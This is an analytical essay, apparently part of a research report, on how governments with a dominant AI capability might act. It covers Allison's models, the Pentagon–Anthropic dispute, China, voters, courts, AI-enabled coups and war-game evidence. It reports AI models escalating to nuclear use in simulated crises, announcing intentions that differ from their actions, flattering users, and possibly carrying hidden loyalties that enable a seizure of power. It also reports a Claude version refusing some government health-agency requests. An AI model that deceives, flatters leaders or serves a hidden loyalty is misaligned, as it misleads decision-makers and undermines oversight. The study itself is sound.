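Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that presidents appoint the officials, choose whom to listen to and can overrule them. He also thought the theory let elected leaders blame the bureaucracy for their own choices. Kennedy's conduct gives the first objection some support. The Cuban missile crisis ended partly because he secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, a decision he made with a handful of advisers and concealed from the rest.

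Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond argued in 1992 that Allison hadn't stated his models precisely enough. They said Model III includes so many influences that it can explain almost any outcome, and Model II underrates what good routines can achieve. Other critics tested the saying that where officials stand depends on where they sit, and found that officials' jobs predict their opinions poorly. For example, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, supported the blockade early on, although the military chiefs did want to attack.

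These are serious faults in a theory meant to predict, but analysts can reduce them by deciding in advance what they would expect under each model. If Model I is right, policy should change when its advantages and disadvantages change. If Model II is right, agencies should keep to existing procedures and timetables even when these no longer make sense. If Model III is right, policy should change when different people gain access to the president, even if nothing abroad has changed.

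### Washington's dispute with Anthropic

The American government's conduct towards Anthropic is unusually well documented because the company sued and officials had to hand over their emails. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the early facts, which are mostly undisputed. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn it told the company to drop all its limits on how the military could use Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

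Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations, so they wouldn't have prevented the attack on air defences described above. The terms were also only contractual. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing them.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's leaders that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave them three days to agree. If they did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from military contractors. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. This second threat treated Anthropic as essential, even though the first treated it as a danger to national security.

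Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the military six months to phase Claude out, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in the first week of March. Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic as supply-chain risk* (2026) notes that no American company had received this designation before, and cites American press reports that the military used Claude in its attack on Iran the weekend after the ban. The six-month allowance probably covered that use. Meanwhile, defence officials were still negotiating with Anthropic and wrote that they were "very close" to a contract.

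Anthropic's Mythos, which is very good at finding software flaws, then made the ban awkward. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum justifying the designation, called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The NSA kept testing it. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, summarising *New York Times* reporting, reports that the agency used it to check American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A former senior official compared giving Mythos up completely to "unilateral disarmament".

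On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order asking companies to let the government examine powerful models before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for this. Trump delayed signing after objections from industry and from his former adviser David Sacks, and the final version allowed 30, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Three days later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster. It also required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling models in use, as The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* explains. Trump addressed the memorandum to fifteen officials, but not to the commerce secretary, whose department tests frontier models and controls exports.

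The administration also imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models in June, then lifted them a few weeks later after agreeing on safeguards with the company. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* covers this episode and the lawsuit. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets the two June directives as a more cautious policy. That is a fair reading of their safety provisions, but the directives also included instructions for agencies to move faster.

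In mid-July the Air Force sent several large contractors a letter telling them to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September. Hindustan Times reports that contractors who ignored the letter risked losing Pentagon business. About a month later the Air Force told them they didn't have to remove the products immediately, though the outcome of the lawsuits could change that.

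On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and wreck an operation. Both rulings could stand because the Pentagon had made two designations under separate laws, and Lin had cancelled only one.

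On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The government thus accepted Anthropic as a partner in policing AI four days after winning the right to treat the company as a security risk.

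The president next tried to put one person in charge. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). A month later the Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which it said would work with Clayton's (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk.

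By early December, Anthropic had asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to reconsider its lawsuit, and the government had urged them not to. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing. The government was now using similar powers against Anthropic, a leading American laboratory, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one. Howard and Lerman (2026), in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, cite the restrictions on DeepSeek as a sign of how important supply-chain powers have become.

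### Disorder or hard bargaining

A single rational government might have done much of this deliberately. It wanted Claude without conditions, so it threatened Anthropic in two ways, punished the company when it refused, and kept using what it needed. Lin's finding that officials wanted "to make a public example" of Anthropic fits this account quite well, because an example would deter other suppliers from setting conditions. Letting the NSA keep Mythos also makes sense if the benefit was large and the supposed danger small.

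This account doesn't explain everything. The Air Force's reversal took up contractors' time and brought the government no obvious benefit. Its September deadline makes more sense under Model II, since the six months Trump had allowed ran out in late August. The shortened review period fits Model III, because the draft changed after well-connected people objected. Lin also found that the Pentagon's only written justification, a four-page memorandum, came after two of the three actions it defended. Its main technical claim, which the government later backed away from, was that Anthropic had a secret way into models after delivering them.

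The assumption that orders are carried out was more accurate than the assumption that the state acts as one. Agencies across the government stopped using Claude, and Lockheed Martin, a large weapons manufacturer, said at once that it would follow the president's direction. Most of the confusion came from orders that conflicted, allowed exceptions or were challenged in court, rather than from defiance. An AI system itself caused one small failure in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the government's public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem.

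The dispute is weak evidence of how a government would behave with a decisive advantage, because neither side had one. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and the quarrel concerned contract terms rather than an attack. A government that believed it had a decisive system might hand it to a few trusted people, and would then act with more unity but hear fewer objections. The record may also exaggerate the disorder, because journalists and judges hear about public disputes but not about agencies that cooperate quietly. Still, the United States was fighting a war with Iran during part of this period, and the emergency didn't produce a consistent policy. The dispute has already lasted longer than the six-to-nine-month lead that American laboratories are thought to have.

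### China's mixed approach to AGI

China's approach to AGI may be less unified than outsiders often imagine. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examines four interpretations of whether Beijing is pursuing AGI and concludes that China's approach is best understood as "a messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing's AI policy, but China's AI community doesn't treat it as the overriding goal, as Silicon Valley does, and may never do so.

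This helps explain why Chan and Johnson reached opposite conclusions about China. An analyst looking for a single Chinese intention has to dismiss either the AGI institute in Beijing or the fact that the national plan barely mentions AGI. Both are easier to explain if officials, cities and companies want different things and the leadership hasn't made them choose.

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg argued in 1988 that China's ministries and provinces bargain over policy and delay what they dislike, although the Party's leaders can impose a decision when they care enough. They called this "fragmented authoritarianism", and it resembles Allison's Model III with a much stronger president.

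A Chinese leader considering the air-defence attack would have some advantages over an American one. Since 2021 China has required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, so the state can learn of a flaw before the public does. A Chinese laboratory could hardly sue its defence ministry, as Anthropic has sued the US Department of Defense. Under Model I, Beijing might therefore be quicker than Washington to turn a company's tool into a government weapon.

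Models II and III give less reason to expect that leaders control what is done in their name. Leaked files from the contractor i-Soon in 2024 showed a private company competing to sell hacking services to several Chinese security agencies. Leaders could easily lose track of what such contractors do for them. After a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in 2023, President Joe Biden said he thought Xi Jinping hadn't known where it was. If Biden was right, an ordinary intelligence collection programme caused a diplomatic crisis without a decision by top leaders. Xi has also removed many senior officers, including two former defence ministers whom the Party expelled in 2024. This may make the remaining officers more obedient, but it also gives them a reason to hide bad news.

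On this evidence, China's leaders could probably compel a company faster than an American president could, but it is less clear that they would know more about what their own agencies were doing. Foreign analysts see far fewer of China's internal arguments, which by itself makes its government look more united. CNAS adds that neither country would dominate simply by building AGI, because the state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power. In each country, the same divided organisations would have to do that work.

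### Whether voters would object

Voters might stop a reckless leader even if officials wouldn't reliably do so. The nearest available evidence about a decisive weapon comes from Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, who have tested how strongly Americans object to using nuclear weapons.

In an experiment they published with Daryl Press in 2013, people read about a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory in Syria. When nuclear and conventional strikes were equally likely to destroy it, about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, about half did. This suggests many people avoided the nuclear strike because they saw no advantage in it, rather than because they considered nuclear weapons forbidden.

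*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) described a war that Iran had begun by sinking an American ship. The president could continue a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to force a surrender:

| Expected Iranian civilian deaths | Preferred the nuclear strike | Would approve if the president ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 55.6% | 59.1% |
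| 2 million | 47.7% | 59.5% |

Raising the number of civilian deaths twentyfold reduced the preference for the nuclear strike by only about eight percentage points and had no visible effect on approval. About two-thirds of people preferred a conventional bombing that would kill 100,000 civilians. When Sagan and Valentino also offered a negotiated settlement, support for the nuclear strike fell to about 40 per cent.

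Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery replied in 2020 that Americans care more about civilians than these numbers imply. In their modified version of the experiment, people were less willing to approve the bombing after considering whether it was legal or ethical. The original scenario also offered only two choices, both terrible, and people answering a survey don't have to live with the result. These objections weaken the claim that most Americans would welcome such an attack, but they don't show that voters would reliably prevent one. If opinion depends so much on which alternatives people hear about, a president who controls the secret information can influence it considerably.

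Politicians pay attention to such opinions. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2020) found in experiments that members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when they learned that the public favoured it. An angry public could therefore push a careful leader towards war. Voters might not hear about an AI cyberattack until it was over, and they might consider it mild because no soldiers had died.

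### Legislatures, courts, allies and staff

Congress controls military spending and can investigate, but it often learns of an operation too late to prevent it. American law generally requires the defence secretary to notify the armed services committees within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation. Even when Congress has time to debate, it may agree with the president. In 2002 it authorised force against Iraq by 296 to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate.

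Congress has begun to prepare for AGI. The *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* requires a Defense Department committee to study advanced AI, including an adversary's use of AGI, and to report by 31 January 2027. The committee must meet at least once every three months. At that rate, it would meet two or three times during a lead as long as the present one. The November 2026 elections may matter more. Engadget expects the new Democratic majorities to investigate how AI companies have dealt with the administration.

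The Anthropic case shows that American courts can protect a company from its government, at least temporarily. Lin suspended the measures before her within a month but did not reach a final judgment until August. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation under the other law. Its judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A company can defend its contract and its right to free speech in court, but a foreign country that fears an attack has no comparable claim, and American judges usually leave decisions about war to the elected branches.

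Allies can withhold bases, intelligence and parts. In March 2003, Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory, so the United States attacked mainly from Kuwait. The refusal made the war harder but didn't prevent it. A cyberattack needs no foreign airfields, and allies might not learn of it until it became public. Their control over chip production would give them more influence, but mostly in a long competition.

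Employees can stop work that depends on them. In 2018 several thousand Google staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let its contract lapse. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies. In 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the Washington court supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor.

Laboratory staff would have more influence over a government with only one leading laboratory, because it couldn't turn to another supplier. But the government would also have more reason to take control of that laboratory. Employees can do little once the military has a working copy of the model, and the June memorandum already tries to stop suppliers from switching models off. Employees who objected could resign, refuse to build the next version or tell the public, but none of these would stop an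 attack already under way.

All these checks work better against a long or public policy than against a quick and secret one. To occupy another country, a holder would need money, soldiers and political support for years, so legislators, allies and voters would have many chances to object. But a disarming cyberattack might need only a presidential order and a few hundred people.

### If a leader used it at home

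A dominant capability could also weaken the domestic institutions meant to restrain its use abroad. Katzke and Futerman's warning about a coup rests on this possibility. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how it might happen. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers, police officers, clerks and technicians, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems replaced these people, fewer would be in a position to refuse.

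Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. A head of government might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone who helps build AI systems might give them a hidden loyalty, which could remain undetected as other agencies adopted the systems. Or a small group might have exclusive access to systems that are much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. The third is closest to a holder's situation, because a government that keeps a decisive system secret from rivals will probably also keep it secret from most of its own institutions.

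Anthropic's two remaining restrictions covered mass surveillance, which could help a government find and disrupt its opponents, and autonomous weapons, which could use force without soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order. Amodei had written in January 2026 that democracies needed firm limits to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". The Pentagon replied that the law, rather than a supplier, should determine what the military may do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argues that a company may refuse to do business with the government, but that keeping control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain.

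The Pentagon's argument is reasonable, since nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that could veto military operations would itself hold a great deal of power. But it is less convincing where the law is out of date. Anthropic told the Pentagon that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, a government can lawfully buy scattered personal data, and AI could combine it into a detailed record of everyone's movements and associations. The obvious answer is for Congress to write the limits into law, where they would apply to every supplier.

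Sceptics of the coup argument point out that someone still has to occupy buildings, arrest people and run the country. In the United States, state governments hold elections and command their own police, and officers swear an oath to the constitution rather than to the president. Several companies also have comparable models, so opponents would have capable AI too. These objections are fairly strong given the AI of 2026. They weaken as robots and automated agencies replace people, and the objection about comparable models fails if a single group holds a system nobody else can match.

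Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with a seizure of power, checking them for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent institutions access to the most capable systems. Shared access seems the most useful, because legislators and courts could then check what the executive told them. But it gives foreign spies more places to steal from, so a holder worried about its lead would resist it.

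Training AI systems to refuse some orders conflicts with what commanders want. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum calls for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". A system that always obeys authorised orders is less likely to fail in battle or act on its own, but it offers no protection if the person giving the orders is trying to seize power. If a system can refuse orders, someone must decide in advance which ones count as unlawful, and a mistake could disable the system in a real war. Governments partly avoid this problem with soldiers by training them to obey lawful orders and leaving courts to judge the difficult cases afterwards, but after a successful coup there might be no independent court to judge them.

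## What exercises with people and with AI models show

War games and crisis exercises provide another kind of evidence. Players take the parts of leaders, read a scenario and decide what to do, and the organisers tell them what happens next. The simplest is a tabletop exercise, which needs only a room, a briefing and a few hours.

Games are good at revealing options that planners have missed. Thomas Schelling, who ran several for American officials, argued that people cannot list things that would never occur to them, but an opponent may think of those things at once. Games also show where officials disagree and what pressures they feel. In 1964 senior American officials played Sigma II, a Pentagon game in which bombing North Vietnam failed to make it give in. The United States began sustained bombing in March 1965, and this also failed to make North Vietnam give in.

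A game can't show how often an outcome would occur in reality. The players in a series share a scenario, a set of rules and often a professional background, so forty games can't be treated as forty separate crises. If ten of the games end in war, it doesn't follow that a quarter of real crises would.

### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

In these exercises, RAND asks players to act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis. A mock national security adviser leads the discussion, and the players recommend a response. According to Girven, one of the RAND researchers involved, the organisers had held 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios by late 2025. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". The players, who included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, spent more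 than 1,400 player-hours on the exercises, which implies about 13 people in a typical session.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that its system has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support. The players must then decide whether their own country already has the lead they feared China would gain.

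Participants often recommended more investment in AI companies and looser energy regulations, and suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to check technical claims for itself, because both halves of the crisis depended on claims about what AI could do.

The players disagreed about how much it would matter to be first. Those who expected a real first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing.

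These people had the same briefing and represented the same country, but their advice depended on what they already believed about the technology. This supports Mueller's argument that stability depends largely on leaders' beliefs about AGI. It also counts against the premise that a state acts as a single decision-maker, since a president could get opposite recommendations by inviting different people to the meeting. Six runs are too few to tell which view would usually prevail.

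RAND has published other scenarios in the *Infinite Potential* series. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of Robot Insurgency, in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten runs of Viral Uplift, in which someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus and causes a pandemic. Its 119 participants included senior government officials. Both scenarios are about responding to an AI disaster, so they provide little evidence of what a government would do with a lead in AI.

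### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a longer game about the AI race itself. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, divided into four teams representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each turn, which covers about two years, a team can take two policy actions and assign its researchers to projects, and it may keep either secret. The teams compete to build "radically transformative AI", roughly AGI. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe, and earlier safety research improves the odds.

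In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Theft of AI secrets was among the most common events in every game, and players whose work had gone well were often shocked to lose it near the end. In about a third of the later games, the Chinese team invaded Taiwan, mainly to take its chip factories. Occasionally one side gained so much cyber power that it had a decisive strategic advantage and the game ended before anyone built the AI. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the AI jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one team cheated.

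No team delayed deployment because of safety concerns, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game and many players knew a good deal about AI risk. Some players did pause development before anyone reached AGI, and those games tended to go better. The power shift problem would explain why some players held back before AGI but none did once they had it. A simpler explanation is that deployment came at the end of the game, when waiting meant giving up the chance to win.

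Other results partly reflect the rules. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so it isn't surprising that governments usually fell behind. The same three people helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' moves and interpreted the results. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They also found that teams usually portrayed China as steady and careful about safety. Since most of the players were in Europe or the United States, this is better evidence of what Western AI specialists think of China than of how China would behave.

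### Players who already have the advantage

Two Moonshots ends soon after an American company claims to have AGI, and Intelligence Rising usually ends when a team deploys its system, so neither game covers the first year of having a dominant capability. Players in both spend most of their time worrying about who will develop it first. The games are therefore better evidence of how rivals and front-runners behave during the race than of how a government would behave after winning it.

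In an experiment reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer had 580 players manage a crisis between nuclear-armed states. Some teams had a secret cyber exploit that worked against the rival's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system was vulnerable. Fear of being vulnerable did not give players an immediate reason to use nuclear weapons, but it encouraged some to automate their forces or give commanders advance permission to fire. Players who had the exploit tended to trust it too much and planned more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces.

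This result fits Burdette and Demelash's view that the state with the advantage is more likely to attack. In Intelligence Rising, however, the attacks often came from the side in second place. The stakes may explain the difference. A team with a vulnerable command system still had other ways to retaliate, but a team about to lose the race in Intelligence Rising could expect its rival to dominate it permanently. A cyber exploit is also much narrower than a dominant AI capability. Still, people in the experiment overestimated a secret advantage that they couldn't test, and that is the mistake the holder of a dominant AI capability would have the most opportunity to make.

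### Whether AI advice would make a holder more rational

One objection to nearly all the evidence from history and psychology is that a state with dominant AI would also have the best adviser any government has ever had. The system could read every intelligence report, look for flaws in a plan, estimate the odds and remind a tired president of the alternatives. Leaders might then make far fewer mistakes than Truman's or Kennedy's advisers did, which would make past decisions a poor guide.

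Better advice from an AI could help leaders understand the capability they have and take small risks of catastrophe seriously. It would do less to keep their aims stable, because an aggressive government can use good advice to pursue aggression more effectively. The advice also helps only if the AI reasons well in a crisis, officials describe the crisis to it fairly, and the leader listens.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how AI models behave in a crisis by having Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, six for each pairing and one for each model against a copy of itself. In every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full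 nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and random accidents sometimes made an action more violent than the model had chosen.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. The results for each model are below. The win-loss records exclude games a model played against a copy of itself.

| Model | Record without a deadline | Record with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic attack |
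|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | 29% |

Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents turned GPT-5.2's less extreme attacks into it twice. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

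GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when a scenario had a deadline. On Payne's scale, where 1,000 is full nuclear war, the median of the highest level it reached in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Payne suspects that its training, in which human raters reward harmless answers, made it reluctant to escalate until defeat seemed certain. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. There were few games, and the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

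A shrinking lead gives its holder a kind of deadline. If the same model can recommend restraint when time seems plentiful and escalation when it seems short, its advice will depend heavily on how officials describe the situation. In Payne's games about rising and declining powers, the models always reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted. But the instructions for some of these games said that the opportunity might not come again, so the result partly reflects those instructions, and an official who wanted a strike could write similar ones.

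The models' forecasts give some reason to hope for better advice. In games without deadlines, Claude's predictions of its opponent's next action missed by an average of only 85 points on the same scale. The worst errors came when an opponent changed its behaviour. In one game, Claude was well ahead with two turns left and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might hide a real attack, but its forecast was still too mild. If an adviser is usually right, a leader may trust it too much on the occasions when it is wrong.

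These results don't prove that the models reason badly, because using a nuclear weapon may be sensible in a game where the aim is to win, no one can die, and the instructions give some leaders reckless personalities. The danger is that a government could also give its AI adviser a narrow aim, such as preserving the lead, and forget to include the other things it cares about.

Earlier studies with weaker models had similar results. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight imaginary countries, and all five escalated to some extent. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on many broad choices but could be more aggressive. Telling the models they were simulating pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference,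 so such a model would be a poor guide to how a particular foreign leader might react. Payne didn't have people play the same games, so his study can't show whether newer models are more or less aggressive than people.

### Flattery, speed and deference

A capable AI adviser may still give leaders the answers they want. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. Later that year Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with about 1,600 people, those who used a flattering model became more certain that they were right, trusted the model more and rated its answers more highly. The experiments concerned personal quarrels, but a president choosing between two AI advisers might also prefer the more flattering one.

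The leader in the earlier example should launch a disarming strike only if its chance of success is above about 95 per cent. Suppose 80 per cent of the plans that reach the leader would work. An honest AI adviser approves 95 per cent of the plans that would work and 5 per cent of those that wouldn't, so a plan it approves has about a 99 per cent chance of success. A flattering adviser approves the same share of the plans that would work but half of those that wouldn't, which lowers the chance to 88 per cent. If the leader thinks the flattering adviser is honest, the leader will strike when waiting would have been better.

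Asking for a second opinion helps only if the advisers make different mistakes. If three flattering systems judged independently and all approved, the chance of success would be about 96 per cent, just high enough to justify the strike. Three copies of the same system would probably share the same bias, and the chance would then stay near 88 per cent. A government with one secret AI far better than any other would struggle to get a useful second opinion.

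Leaders may also defer to AI even if it doesn't flatter them. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, warn that automation bias, the tendency to trust and follow a computer's output, could affect decisions to go to war. They think language models make this worse because their answers sound human, so leaders may believe that the system has weighed the evidence and the ethics as a person would. Leaders could also blame the system for the decision. Erskine and Miller argue that these models don't really deliberate or exercise judgement, which many AI researchers would dispute. But the warning applies either way, because people have even more reason to stop checking a system that reasons well most of the time.

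In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reported an experiment in which 9,000 people in nine countries identified aircraft with help from an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance appeared among those who knew a little about AI, as many heads of government probably do, and levelled off among those who knew most.

Competition may leave them less time to check. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, describes a future in which rival governments' AI systems exchange dozens of moves a day and leaders are afraid to interrupt. At two dozen moves a day, such systems would make more than 300 moves in the 13 days that Kennedy and his advisers had for the Cuban missile crisis. A president could approve the general strategy but could hardly approve each move. Mazarr also tested strategic scenarios on Claude, ChatGPT and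 Gemini and found that even models that recognized the danger of escalation could keep escalating, though he calls this evidence anecdotal.

Leaders may also refuse to give up control. Mazarr suggests they could be too arrogant, or too unsure of the results, ever to hand strategy over completely. Keeping control would protect them from a bad adviser but also reduce the benefit of a good one. In 1941 Stalin dismissed repeated warnings that Germany was about to invade, including some from his own spies, and he might have dismissed a more accurate report too. Advice improves a decision only if it can change the leader's mind, and a leader who has just won a race for dominance may be especially hard to persuade.

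AI advice would probably prevent some ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking a report or misjudging how long a military operation would take. It would help less with a disarming strike, where Fearon's objection that nobody could check the predictions still applies. To use AI advice well, a holder would need officials who could question the system, several competing systems and a leader willing to hear that the plan was bad, but such a government would already be fairly careful.

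### How far to trust the exercises

Players in an exercise know that nobody will die. This can make them reckless, because they want to see what happens, or unusually restrained, because colleagues are watching. Reid Pauly's 2018 study of declassified American Cold War games found that expert players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But Paul Bracken, who took part in a 1983 Pentagon game called Proud Prophet, recalls that it ended in a nuclear war with about half a billion dead. In his account, the real defence secretary secretly took part, and the players used actual American war plans. Those plans may have left players less room for restraint than more abstract games did.

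Organisers can also protect their own assumptions. In Millennium Challenge, a large American military exercise in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper played the enemy and sank much of the US fleet with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. Designers of a game about AI have even more freedom, because they have to decide what the technology can do. Players will probably fight over AGI if it brings permanent dominance under the rules, but most will see less reason to if rivals catch up within a year.

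Another concern is that experts, students and members of the public stand in for heads of government, as they did in the experiments on overconfidence in war games. This may matter less than it seems. Joshua Kertzer (2022) examined 162 cases in which researchers had tried the same experimental change on political elites and on the public, and concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. Much of the gap between elite and public opinion on foreign policy came from differences in who belongs to each group rather than from special expertise.

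Kertzer's evidence makes it more reasonable to use exercises with ordinary players to learn how a change in the scenario affects decisions. It doesn't establish that an exercise predicts what a particular president would do, because heads of government are a small and unusual part of any elite. A president also has years of experience with the same rivals and advisers, while players may have just met.

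More informative games would vary one fact at a time. Organisers could give many teams the same crisis, tell some that they have a decisive AI lead and others that they are level with their rivals, and see whether their demands differ. They could also continue the games for several simulated years, replace some of the leaders and let the lead shrink. Players still wouldn't feel the fear of a real war, but the games would at least test people who have the advantage instead of people who are racing to get it.

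## How to model state decisions without assuming careful leaders

Even after a well-designed exercise, an analyst still has to judge how likely a particular government is to act as the players did. The evidence doesn't justify assuming that leaders will be careful, or that they will be reckless. Truman's government showed restraint while it had an atomic monopoly, but George W. Bush's invaded Iraq. It is better to write down several *decision models* and estimate how likely each is to be right. A decision model is an explicit rule, or set of rules, for how a government turns information and aims into action.

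### Building the models

To judge whether a government with a dominant AI capability would use it to attack another state or threaten one to win concessions, an analyst starts by naming the people who would decide. For an American cyberattack, they would include the president, the defence secretary, the head of the military's cyber command and probably the chief executive of the company that built the system. Segal calls the leading laboratories "powerful geopolitical actors in their own right", so a list of only officials would be incomplete. The analyst should also note who can act alone, who can block a decision and who can only advise.

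The modeller next writes down what each person knows and wants. A president may have heard only a company's description of its system, while government testers have seen it fail. Beliefs about the technology need particular attention because they affected how seriously players in the Two Moonshots exercise, described by Predd and colleagues, considered measures that could destabilise a crisis. The modeller has to infer aims from earlier budgets, speeches and costly policies rather than from the decision the model is meant to predict. Where the evidence allows two readings, as with Xi's remark about losing control of AI, the analysis should include both.

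The analyst can then write rules for how each kind of leader decides. For example, a threat might have a 70 per cent chance of success, with a gain of 1 if it succeeds and a loss of 4 if it fails. A calculating leader works out that its expected value is 0.7 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.5, and does not make it. A reckless leader might add 15 percentage points to the chance of success and count only half the possible loss. This leader values the threat at 0.85 − 0.15 × 2, or 0.55, and makes it.

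In a divided government, nobody makes this calculation for the state as a whole. A model might instead assume that the government makes a threat if the defence secretary and the intelligence chief both want one and the president doesn't stop them, or if one agency acts without asking.

"Reckless" here means an error of a stated size, which historians can compare with real decisions. An analyst could add a model of a leader who gambles to avoid losing a lead, or of one who trusts a flattering AI adviser. But every extra model needs its own evidence, and three or four are probably enough.

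### An invented example

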